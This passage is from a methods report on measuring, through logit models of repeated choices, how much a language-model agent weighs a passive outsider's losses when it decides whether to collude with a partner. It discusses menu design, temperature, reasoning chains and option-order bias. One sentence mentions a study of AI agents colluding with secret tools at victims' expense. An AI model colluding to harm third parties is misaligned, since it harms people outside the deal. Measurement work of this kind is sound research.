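| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The first agent puts no weight on the outsider and negative weight on its partner's gains, while the third weights both equally. Yet all four agents have the same log-odds on each menu (0.8, 1.8 and 0.4). Adding any amount t to β_out and 1.5t to each of the other two coefficients changes no prediction, because the extra weight on the outsider exactly offsets the extra weight on the insiders' gains. Statisticians call this collinearity. Even a million answers to these three menus would give precise choice percentages but no better estimate of w.

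Dropping the partner's payoff from the regression only hides the problem. The software then returns w = 0.2 for all four agents, which is correct only for the second, whose v is zero.

A fourth menu, in which the agent and partner gain 4 each as before but the outsider loses only 4, distinguishes the agents in the table. The first agent colludes 69% of the time on this menu, the second 83%, the third 96% and the fourth more than 99%. An observed rate near 83% now points to w = 0.2.

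The fourth menu has to depart far enough from the pattern that the agents' collusion rates differ measurably. If the outsider had lost 11 instead of 4, the three coefficients would still have a unique solution in principle, but the second agent would collude 71% of the time and the third 75%. With 100 answers, the standard error of each rate is more than four percentage points, so the researcher couldn't tell the two agents apart.

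### Choosing informative menus

Standard design theory turns this into a calculation. Write x_i for the list of payoff changes (a_i, b_i, c_i) on menu i, which the researcher shows n_i times. The information matrix of the logit model is

$$M = \sum_i n_i\,P_i(1-P_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top},$$

and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients. A D-optimal design is the set of menus and repetitions that makes the determinant of M as large as possible, which makes the joint confidence region for the coefficients as small as possible. Menus 1 to 3 alone have a determinant of zero.

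Menus near indifference are the most informative because the factor P(1 − P) is largest there. It is 0.25 when the agent colludes half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one answer at 50% is as informative as about 25 answers at 99%. If concern for the outsider shifts the log-odds by 0.1, the choice rate moves by 2.5 percentage points near indifference and by 0.1 percentage points at 99%.

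The payoffs in x_i, by contrast, should vary widely, because a wide spread of losses makes the slope easier to estimate. Suppose v is known to be 0, w = 0.2, β_own = 0.5, the agent gains 4, and there are 100 answers to each of two menus.

| Outsider's losses | Colludes | Standard error of w | Standard error of β_own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 12 | 83% and 69% | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| 4.6 and 35.4 | 82% and 18% | 0.019 | 0.08 |
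| 16 and 24 | 60% and 40% | 0.014 | 0.18 |

The second row is the D-optimal pair, with one menu on each side of the indifference point (a loss of 20). The first row's menus would need more than three times as many answers to reach the same determinant. The third row's menus are closer to indifference, so they estimate w even better but β_own much worse, because at the indifference point the choice rate is one half however noisy the agent is. A researcher who wants only w should lean towards the third row, and one who also wants to predict choices on new menus should prefer the second.

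These designs depend on the coefficients that the experiment is supposed to estimate. A short pilot gives rough values, and the researcher can then choose the remaining menus and update as answers arrive. Bruhin and colleagues instead spread their menus out. They used 39 two-person games in three sets of 13: one with the chooser always behind, one with the chooser always ahead and one that mixed the two. Within each set they varied how much the chooser had to give up to change the other person's payoff, with the finest steps around a weight of zero, to separate selfish people from mildly altruistic ones. Anyone who suspects that an agent's w is small needs similar menus, because an agent with w = 0.02 is indifferent only when a gain of 1 is set against a loss of 50 to outsiders.

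A researcher who can read the logit scores directly has no sampling error to reduce, so it matters much less whether the model is nearly indifferent between the options. Collinear menus are still useless for identifying the weight on outsiders.

### When one number is not enough

A constant w means that every unit the outsider loses counts the same. With the insiders' payoffs fixed, the log-odds of colluding should then fall linearly as the outsider's loss grows. A researcher needs at least three sizes of loss to check this.

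A linear model can fail because losses and gains carry different weights. An agent might give up 0.5 units to spare an outsider a one-unit loss but only 0.1 to provide a one-unit gain. On menus that mix the two, a linear fit would give a weight somewhere in between, depending on the mix. Since w is defined in terms of losses, the menus used to estimate it should contain losses. Human data offer little guidance on how the two weights differ. *Inferring Hidden Motives* used payoffs from 1 to 5 and acknowledges that its participants could never truly lose anything.

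Concern per unit may also shrink as amounts grow. If an agent's distaste for an outsider's loss L is 0.8 times the square root of L, the implied w is 0.4 for a loss of 4 and 0.08 for a loss of 100. People in *Inferring Hidden Motives* showed the opposite pattern over the study's narrow range of payoffs. The average exponent was 1.34 on changes in the other person's payoff and 0.83 on changes in their own, so doubling both changes multiplied the first effect by about 2.5 and the second by about 1.8. When the exponents differ, how much of their own payoff a person will give up per unit of the other's depends on the stakes, so there is no single w to report.

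Andreoni and Miller (2002) used a form in which w depends on how well off each party is. *Inferring Hidden Motives* describes it as giving the two payoffs weights that sum to one and a shared exponent, which sets how easily one payoff can replace the other. With a weight of 0.75 on oneself and an exponent of 0.5, w is 1/3 when the two parties have the same amount, 1/6 when the other has four times as much and 2/3 when the other has a quarter as much. An exponent of 1 makes w constant again. Bruhin and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to their own data and couldn't reject the simpler piecewise-linear form, though they note that their menus weren't designed to detect curvature.

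An agent may apply a threshold to outsiders' losses instead of a weight. If it refuses any deal in which an outsider loses more than 10 and ignores smaller losses, it appears to have w = 0 on menus below the threshold and a very large w on menus above it. The researcher can test for this by raising the agent's own gain on a menu where the outsider loses more than 10. An agent with a weight will accept once its gain is large enough, while one with a strict limit will keep refusing.

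### How a missing motive distorts the estimate

When a fitted utility function lacks a term for some motive, the remaining terms absorb its effect. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from studying people. In the main experiment of *Inferring Hidden Motives*, 73 students played binary dictator games with payoffs drawn at random, so that the games could cover all 625 possible combinations. The analysis compared 526 utility functions by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. A difference of 10 on this criterion conventionally counts as decisive. The best function had separate terms for the chooser's payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead. Removing the term for the other's payoff worsened the criterion by about 442, and merging the two inequality terms worsened it by about 233.

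Leaving one motive out of the utility function can inflate the estimate of another. On average, the estimated weight on the other player's payoff was only 0.05, while the estimated dislike of being ahead was 0.26. If the function had no inequality terms, much of that dislike would appear as concern for the other player. The reverse error happens too. Bellemare and colleagues (2008) found a large amount of inequality aversion with a model that ruled out altruism, and Bruhin and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be the reason. They add that the difference in results could instead arise because their own participants were all students. In a German sample of 3,500 people, about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind.

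Anyone who pools w over several prompts or models has to choose how to average it, and the choice can change the result considerably. *Inferring Hidden Motives* gives a headline figure that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which corresponds to a w of 0.11. This is the average ratio among 30 choosers, after the analysis excluded those with negative weights. The same 30 people put on average 75.5% of their combined weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one, or a w of 0.32. Dividing the average weights of all 73 choosers gives a w of about 0.07. All three calculations are correct, but the first averages ratios, the second averages shares and the third divides averages.

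Adding terms to the function can improve the fit, but some of the parameters may be hard to estimate. In simulations with 60 choices per chooser, fitting the seven-parameter function recovered the weights on the two payoffs well (correlations with the true values of 0.83 and 0.86) but two of the exponents badly (0.39 and 0.37). The plain weighted sum, which assumes a constant w, is clearly too simple for human data, where it ranked 273rd of the 526 functions. When the analysis allowed two functions instead of one, the second fitted slightly more than half of the participants better. Whether language models need the extra terms is an open question, but collecting enough answers to find out costs little. It is sensible to fit the linear form and at least one form with inequality terms and a harm term, and to report how much w differs between them.

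### Third-party payoffs and language models

Economists had tried the Charness–Rabin games on language models by 2023, when the first draft of Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used versions of GPT-3. The current version moves those results to an appendix and has four later models, all since superseded, play six of the two-person dictator games 100 times each. With no further instructions, Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to pick the larger total payoff. Models told to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff mostly chose accordingly.

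These results are shares of choices, and Horton and colleagues didn't fit a utility function to them. To imitate people, they instead fitted a mixture of personas to the human choices. For GPT-4o, the closest match was 53% selfish, 37% total-maximising and 10% fairness-minded. Mixtures like this complicate estimates of w, because a blend of purely selfish and purely total-maximising answers can produce the same pooled rates as one agent with a moderate weight on others. If different wordings bring out different personas in a model, a single fitted w could describe none of them.

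No published experiment appears to give a language model payoffs for itself, a partner and a passive third party and then estimate w from its choices. Horton and colleagues' games and Perrault and Wilder's menus of credits involve only two parties. The study of voluntary collusion with secret tools includes victims, but it measures their losses, not how much the colluders would have given up to spare them.

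Charness and Rabin's experiments with people include a game close to the one needed to estimate w, the weight on the outsider. One player chose between an allocation that gave all three players 575 and another that gave the chooser 600, a second player 900 and a third 300. Compared with the equal split, the unequal allocation gave the chooser 25 more, the second player 325 more and the third player 275 less. Of 24 choosers, 13 kept the equal split. If we treat this near-even division as indifference and the second player as a partner with weight v, then w is 0.09 when v = 0, 0.68 when v = 0.5 and 1.27 when v = 1. A dislike of inequality would explain the choices just as well. Running the game on a language model would separate these explanations if the three payoff changes varied independently and the third player sometimes started out richer than the chooser.

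## Sampled answers and temperature

Buchanan and Foster prove that a one-token answer is an exact case of the logit model, with the logit scores as utilities and the temperature τ as the scale of the noise. The terms can confuse newcomers because economists use "logit" for the choice model, while machine-learning researchers, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, usually call the raw scores "logits".

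The proof holds for any scores, so it does not show that every language model has preferences. Suppose an agent scores label A three points above label B on every menu, no matter which option carries which label. Its answers fit a logit model exactly, with a utility of 3 for A and 0 for B, yet it has no view about collusion. Transitivity within a single prompt is not evidence of preferences either, because any list of numbers can be put in order.

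The falsifiable claim is that the scores follow a utility that depends only on the payoffs, with the same scale κ on every menu. Only comparisons between prompts can test it.

### Estimating from scores and from choices

Buchanan and Foster tested it on menus of two investment portfolios. They defined a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus a risk penalty equal to a risk-aversion coefficient times the average squared return. With returns in percent, an expected return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 give an average squared return of 1,000. Like w, risk aversion is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, so the scale κ cancels.

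For seven models with public weights, the researchers recorded the scores of labels A and B in a single pass through the network. They then regressed the gap between the scores on the differences in expected return and in average squared return. Temperature (τ) does not affect this estimate because the model computes the scores before the sampler divides them by τ. For five proprietary models, they set τ to 1, presented each estimation menu 20 times and fitted a logit model to the answer counts by maximum likelihood.

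Both estimators also work for the outsider weight. In the running example, w = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and v is known to be 0. Two passes through the network, one for a loss of 12 and one for a loss of 4, give w exactly. Using 100 sampled answers to each menu instead leaves a standard error of about 0.05.

Sampled answers vary by chance, and collecting more of them reduces the resulting error. Scores are the same every time for the same prompt, so any scatter around the regression line means that the equation doesn't fully describe them, and repeating the prompt won't reduce it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared token probabilities with sampled choices over 1,000 runs of a question about buying Pampers. At temperature 1, the two had nearly the same average, but the sampled choices varied much more from run to run.

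### How stable the scores were

All twelve models were available in June 2026, and none reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster built the menus from 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They showed each menu in both orders, which let them subtract the effect of position from most of the results. Their estimates used a D-optimal set of 680 menus for the public models and 400 for the proprietary ones, leaving out menus where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk.

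They ran six tests before estimating anything. Completeness is the probability that the model names an option on the menu. It was above 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Monotonicity requires a model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. Continuity requires a model to pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it. Every model scored 1.000 on both monotonicity and continuity.

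The other three tests gave more varied results. Transitivity checks whether a model that prefers a to b and b to c in separate prompts also prefers a to c. Reflexivity puts the same portfolio under both labels, and its index is 1 if the model splits its choices evenly and 0 if it always picks the same label. Independence of irrelevant alternatives adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others. Its index is 1 if the odds between the original two don't change.

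| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Scale κ | Risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.48 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
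| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.04 | 0.004 |

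Nine of the twelve models have a reflexivity index below 0.1. GPT-4o's index of 0.009 means that it picked one label more than 99% of the time when both labels described the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since either answer leads to the same allocation. But their appendix shows that position can also affect choices between different portfolios. Position never determined a public model's choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. However, these models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time on menus that traded return against risk, and 42% of the time on menus of two roughly equal portfolios. Position matters most on menus near indifference, which are also the best menus for estimating w.

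The index for irrelevant alternatives is 2/(1 + e^{|D|}), where D is the change in log-odds when the third portfolio appears. Gemma 4's 0.122 therefore corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. But log-odds are κ times utility, and κ is nearly forty times larger for Gemma 4. Dividing by κ turns the shifts into 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4 and 4.1 for Llama, though these figures are rough because each index is an average over many menus. Llama, which has the best score, may therefore be less stable in terms of utility than Gemma 4, which has the worst. A study that uses only two-option menus avoids this problem, but its estimate of w may not predict choices on longer menus.

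All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral. Between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation, a chooser prefers the riskier portfolio if its risk aversion is below 0.0037. Qwen therefore prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. But the fitted equations predict fairly even splits, with Qwen taking the riskier portfolio 53% of the time and Ministral 40%, because the gap in utility is small for Qwen and κ is small for Ministral. Ministral's estimate fell to 0.0043 under each of two other wordings of the prompt, so the range is partly due to the wording.

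To check the estimator, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a known level of risk aversion and then measured it on menus it had not seen in training. A target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. They report that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors away from the targets. The differences are small in practical terms (13% and 1%). The check shows that the estimator can recover a utility function when the model has one of the assumed form. Only the six tests address whether a model without this training has one.

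### What temperature does to the estimates

In the running example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles both coefficients and raises the rate of collusion from 69% to 83%, while w stays at 0.2.

| Temperature | Colludes when the outsider loses 12 | Colludes when the outsider loses 4 | β_own | β_out | w | Standard error of w, 100 answers per menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
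| 2 | 60% | 69% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 69% | 83% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 96% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | usually no finite estimate |

The last column shows that temperature affects how precisely w is estimated, even though it doesn't affect w itself. Lowering the temperature improves precision at first, because payoffs then explain more of the variation in answers. If the temperature is too low, the agent always gives the same answer to a given menu, and the data show only which menus lie on each side of the indifference point.

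A researcher who pools answers from several temperatures has to make the coefficients proportional to 1/τ. The easiest way is to divide every payoff change by τ before fitting. Ignoring temperature can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the researcher shows the menu with a loss of 12 at τ = 0.5 and the menu with a loss of 4 at τ = 1, and the agent colludes 83% of the time on both. A regression that ignores temperature would estimate w as zero, as if the outsider's loss made no difference.

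Varying the temperature adds no new kind of information about w. Three collinear menus that can't separate w from v at one temperature can't do so at another, because changing τ only multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. Varying the temperature does test the model, though, because if the final draw is the only source of noise, separate fits at each temperature should give the same w, and β_own times τ should be constant. Buchanan and Foster propose a version of this check but kept τ at 1 for all their sampled choices.

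Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, ran an experiment that comes close to this test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, chose which insurance claims to investigate and which urn gambles to take, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner fitted a logit model whose sensitivity parameter corresponds to κ/τ. For GPT-4o on the urn gambles, the parameter fell as expected, from 107 at a temperature of 0.3 to 52 at 1.5. But if it were proportional to 1/τ, it would have fallen to about 21, well below the estimate's 90% credible interval of 36 to 80.

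Claude's results depart even further from the rule, which predicts a fivefold fall in sensitivity between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Its sensitivity on the urns was 56 at the lower temperature and 66 at the higher. Helzner calls the Claude results inconclusive because the experiment could have missed a moderate decline, but a fivefold one is hard to reconcile with the intervals (38 to 84 at the lower temperature, 45 to 100 at the higher). These results don't contradict the proof, which covers one-token answers, because both models wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble before choosing, and the temperature setting applied to both the assessments and the choice. Much of the noise in such a system apparently doesn't come from the final draw.

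Temperature also can't reveal a preference that the scores don't contain. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models that book travel and similar services, found five models that kept choosing the same position on the screen. Four of them still did when the temperature was raised from 0 to 0.7. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, became less rigid, but its choices responded only weakly to price. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between two patients at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, and the preferred patient usually stayed the same. For a one-token answer, temperature can't change which option is more likely, so any reversal must come from small samples when the probabilities are near 50%, or from text the model writes before answering.

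### Truncated sampling and restricted interfaces

Many systems sample from only part of the softmax distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes both as setting the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, after the sampler has applied the temperature. For Qwen3's reasoning mode, the recommended settings are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95.

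On a two-option menu, a p of 0.95 removes the less likely option whenever the other has a probability of 95% or more. An agent that would collude 96% of the time therefore always colludes, while one that would collude 94% of the time is unaffected. In the running example at τ = 0.5, the rate stays at 83% when the outsider loses 12 but rises from 96% to 100% when it loses 4, and the logit estimate becomes infinite. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by setting p to 1. If the researcher can't change p, 100% is better read as "at least 95%". With the 83% rate known exactly, that places w between 0.19 and 0.33.

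Interfaces also limit what a researcher can observe. At the time of Buchanan and Foster's study, Google's interface returned the log-probability of the first token, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's did not. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the score gap divided by τ, so a single query to Google's model could replace the 20 to 50 queries that each diagnostic menu needed elsewhere.

Some interfaces restrict the temperature as well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports that Anthropic's extended-thinking interface doesn't accept a temperature of zero and that OpenAI's Responses interface uses a non-zero default. An unknown temperature makes it impossible to recover κ, but it doesn't distort w as long as it stays constant. If a provider changes the temperature between two batches of questions, pooling the batches can produce the same error as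 ignoring τ.

### When the model reasons before answering

Softmax sampling is equivalent to the logit model only for a single draw. A model that reasons before answering makes hundreds or thousands of draws, and different chains of thought can produce different scores for the final label. Suppose half of the chains end with log-odds of 4 in favour of colluding and the other half with log-odds of −2. The model colludes 98% of the time after the first kind of chain and 12% of the time after the second, so its overall rate is 55%.

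Halving the temperature of the final token alone changes the log-odds to 8 and −4, which makes the two rates nearly 100% and 2% and the overall rate 0.51. As that temperature falls further, the overall rate approaches 0.5, because the remaining randomness is in which chain the model writes. If an ordinary logit model had produced the original 0.55, halving the temperature would have raised the rate to 0.60, and lowering it further would have brought the rate close to 1.

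In practice the temperature setting usually applies to the whole chain, which makes its effect harder to predict. Suppose 60% of chains open in a way that leads to final log-odds of colluding of −0.2, and the other 40% open in a way that leads to log-odds of 2. At τ = 1 the agent colludes 62% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always takes the more common opening and then the more likely label, so it always competes. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the same mechanism with a model working out 2 + 2, where low temperatures favour starting with a guess even though starting with a plan would lead to the right answer more often.

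The effect on w depends on what varies between chains. If reasoning only adds symmetric noise to the log-odds, the indifference point does not move and still gives w. The estimate is much less reliable if the chains differ in how they treat the outsider. Let β_own = 2 and v = 0, and suppose half of the chains include the outsider's loss with w = 0.4 while the other half omit it. When the agent gains 4, it colludes 99.6% of the time at a loss of 4, 58% at a loss of 12 and 50% at a loss of 30. A logit model fitted to the first two menus gives w = 0.32, and one fitted to the last two gives w = 0.13. The rate would stay at 50% for larger losses, and such a plateau is a sign that the answers mix different lines of reasoning.

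Researchers who can read the scores can separate the two sources of noise. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines, for any point in a chain, the probability of each final answer given the reasoning so far. Researchers can read this probability at the end of many chains to see how much the chains disagree. In the example with log-odds of 4 and −2, differences between chains account for three-quarters of the variance in the answers. Researchers without access to the scores have to generate a new chain for every answer and can fit a mixed logit, a logit model whose coefficients vary between draws. Drawing 100 labels after one chain would measure that chain's effect very precisely but give little information about the others.

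Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily restore the one-token case, because some models may still write something before the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) investigates this problem in models with an explicit thinking switch. Buchanan and Foster's completeness test would help detect it, because the first token would then often not be a label.

### Choices with reasoning on and off

Recent studies conflict on whether reasoning makes choices more stable, partly because they measure different kinds of stability. Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, three times each with reasoning on and three times with it off. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Within either setting, a model's three verdicts differed on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

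These figures suggest that most verdicts are far from indifference, but three samples are too few to estimate a choice probability. A model that gives the same verdict 90% of the time would still produce three identical answers 73% of the time. The average length of reasoning also ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the ranking of the models may reflect how much each one wrote.

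In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), two models answered the same closed-ended questions about medical images three times at a temperature of 0.8. Reasoning reduced the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.8% and that of Seed1.5-VL by 0.84%, as one would expect if different chains of reasoning lead to different answers.

Reasoning can nevertheless make a model's choices track the desirability of the options more closely. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements at a temperature of zero. They then measured the share of outcomes for which a model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Turning reasoning on raised that share from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from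 54% to 74% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only four percentage points, and GLM-4.5 fell from 80% to 71%.

The evidence on order effects conflicts more directly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models were less sensitive than conversational ones to the order and framing of risky options, and came closer to maximising the expected payoff. But when Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position grew in all four.

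| Model | Position effect in log-odds, without and with reasoning | Scale κ | Risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.009 → 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.011 → 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

The scale κ also rose, which would have increased the position effect even if its size in units of utility had stayed the same. But the increase remains after dividing by κ. For Llama the effect goes from the equivalent of about 4 percentage points of expected return to about 14, and for Qwen from 1 to almost 2 in the opposite direction. The two studies may differ because small models that explain themselves on request behave differently from models that developers have trained to reason.

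Risk aversion fell by almost half in two of the four models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Risk aversion, like w, is a ratio of coefficients, so a change in scale can't explain these shifts. An outsider weight estimated from one-token answers may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's choices after reasoning, and researchers who want to predict those choices should estimate w with reasoning on.

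## Option order and wording

Collecting more answers to the same prompt reduces sampling noise but not error caused by the prompt itself. Suppose an agent's true log-odds of colluding are 0.8, and listing an option first, under the label A, adds 3 to its log-odds. A researcher who always lists "collude" first will measure log-odds of about 3.8. The standard error falls from about 0.7 with 100 answers to 0.07 with 10,000, so the extra answers only make the researcher more confident in an estimate that is too high by 3. The researcher can detect the error only by also using another prompt variant (a different wording or layout of the same menu).

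Option order is easier to handle than wording because a researcher can present a two-option menu in both possible orders. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a question, so any set of wordings is a sample, and the error from wording shrinks only as researchers add more wordings.

### Correcting for order bias

When "collude" comes first, the agent chooses it with probability 0.98. When it comes second, "compete" gets the bonus, and the log-odds of colluding fall to −2.2, a probability of 0.10. The two probabilities average 0.54, which implies log-odds of 0.16, but the log-odds without the bonus are 0.8, a probability of 0.69. Averaging doesn't cancel the bonus because it raises the probability by 0.29 when "collude" is first and lowers it by 0.59 when "collude" is second.

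They do cancel in log-odds, which is where Buchanan and Foster make their correction. Let g₁ be the log-odds of label A over label B when A is "collude", and g₂ the same quantity when A is "compete". Here g₁ is 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 and g₂ is −0.8 + 3 = 2.2. Half the difference recovers the true value:

$$\frac{g_1-g_2}{2}=\frac{3.8-2.2}{2}=0.8.$$

Half the sum gives the bonus, 3.

The running example, with w = 0.2, v = 0 and β_own = 0.5, illustrates the effect on the outsider weight using two menus on which the outsider loses 12 or 4.

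| Method | Log-odds, loss of 12 | Log-odds, loss of 4 | Estimated w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Collude" always first | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.08 |
| "Collude" always second | −2.2 | −1.4 | none, since β_own is negative |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Half the difference in log-odds | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

Averaging the probabilities works fairly well here because it shrinks β_own and β_out by similar factors, which is partly luck. For an agent with the same w but β_own = 2 and a bonus of 6, averaging gives an estimated w of 0.31.

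Half-differences are awkward to compute from sampled answers. An agent that colludes with probability 0.98 will collude in all of 20 answers about 67% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. It is better to fit a single logit model to the answers from both orders, with an extra term for position. Buchanan and Foster do this for proprietary models, using a constant that captures the average advantage of label A.

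### When the bias depends on the menu

Correcting for position with a single constant works only if position has the same effect on every menu, and Buchanan and Foster's own results contradict this. For Qwen 3 8B, the average advantage of label A was 0.30 on their main set of menus but about −0.99 on menus drawn at random from the same grid of portfolios, with a range of −1.06 to −0.92 across ten such draws. For Ministral 3 8B, the advantage was about 0.4 on the main menus but, judging from its reflexivity index, roughly 3 when both labels described the same portfolio. A researcher who measured the advantage on identical options and subtracted it on other menus would overcorrect badly.

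Half-differences still work under this kind of variation because they compare each menu only with its own reversed version. They fail when the bonus differs between the two orders of one menu. If the bonus for coming first is 3 for "collude" but only 1 for "compete", the corrected log-odds are 1.8 and 2.6 instead of 0.8 and 1.6, and the estimate of w falls to 0.13. The two orders of one menu can't reveal this error because they give two numbers for three unknowns (two bonuses and a preference).

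The leftover error acts like a fixed liking for the option "collude", so a researcher who varies the agent's own gain across menus can estimate that liking separately and still recover w. The problem is worse if the agent attends less to losses it reads about last, because w itself then differs between the two orders. In that case the researcher should report both values.

### Label, position and direction

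*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute over whether models favour an option's position or its label. One of the studies it reviews moved labels between positions and found that the label mattered more. Another found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random, but if A was always listed first, this result can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models menus of up to 160 options and found that their answers shifted towards the top as the menus grew. The shift remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so position has an effect of its own, at least on long menus.

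Estimating w from two-option menus doesn't require knowing whether the bias comes from an option's label or its position. Swapping the options changes both, so the half-difference removes the two effects together. The cause matters more for predicting choices in settings without lettered options.

The direction of the bias also varies between models. In four-option tests, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last. Pooling models can therefore hide the bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten culturally distinct answers to 2,182 dilemmas, balanced the order, and judged the overall effect of position negligible. Yet when models chose the answer representing Confucian Asia, it was listed first in 15.6% of cases, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect.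 Models therefore chose it about 1.7 times as often when it was first as in an average other position, which is equivalent to a bonus of roughly 0.5 in log-odds. A bonus of that size would move an evenly split two-option choice to 62%. The figure also averages over models whose biases may point in opposite directions.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models showed less position bias on multiple-choice tests, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it in almost all models. This conflicts with the larger position effects that Buchanan and Foster found when small models explained themselves first. One possible explanation is that a test question has a correct answer, which a model can find by reasoning. Finding it widens the gap between the options until position no longer matters. There is no such answer to find when the model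 is nearly indifferent between the options.

### Order stability in 30 models

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon, which worked as a deadline. The choice was a matter of preference when there was no deadline, but a deadline of one to five years made the smaller sum the correct answer because only it could arrive in time.

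Each model answered 960 prompts, one for each combination of ten time horizons (counting "none" as one), three rewards, eight descriptions of the situation, two label formats and two option orders. The table gives the percentage of prompt pairs in which a model made the same choice in both orders.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
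| None | 98 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 month | 29 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 23 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 years | 65 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 years | 83 | 6 | 100 | 94 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 98 | 73 |

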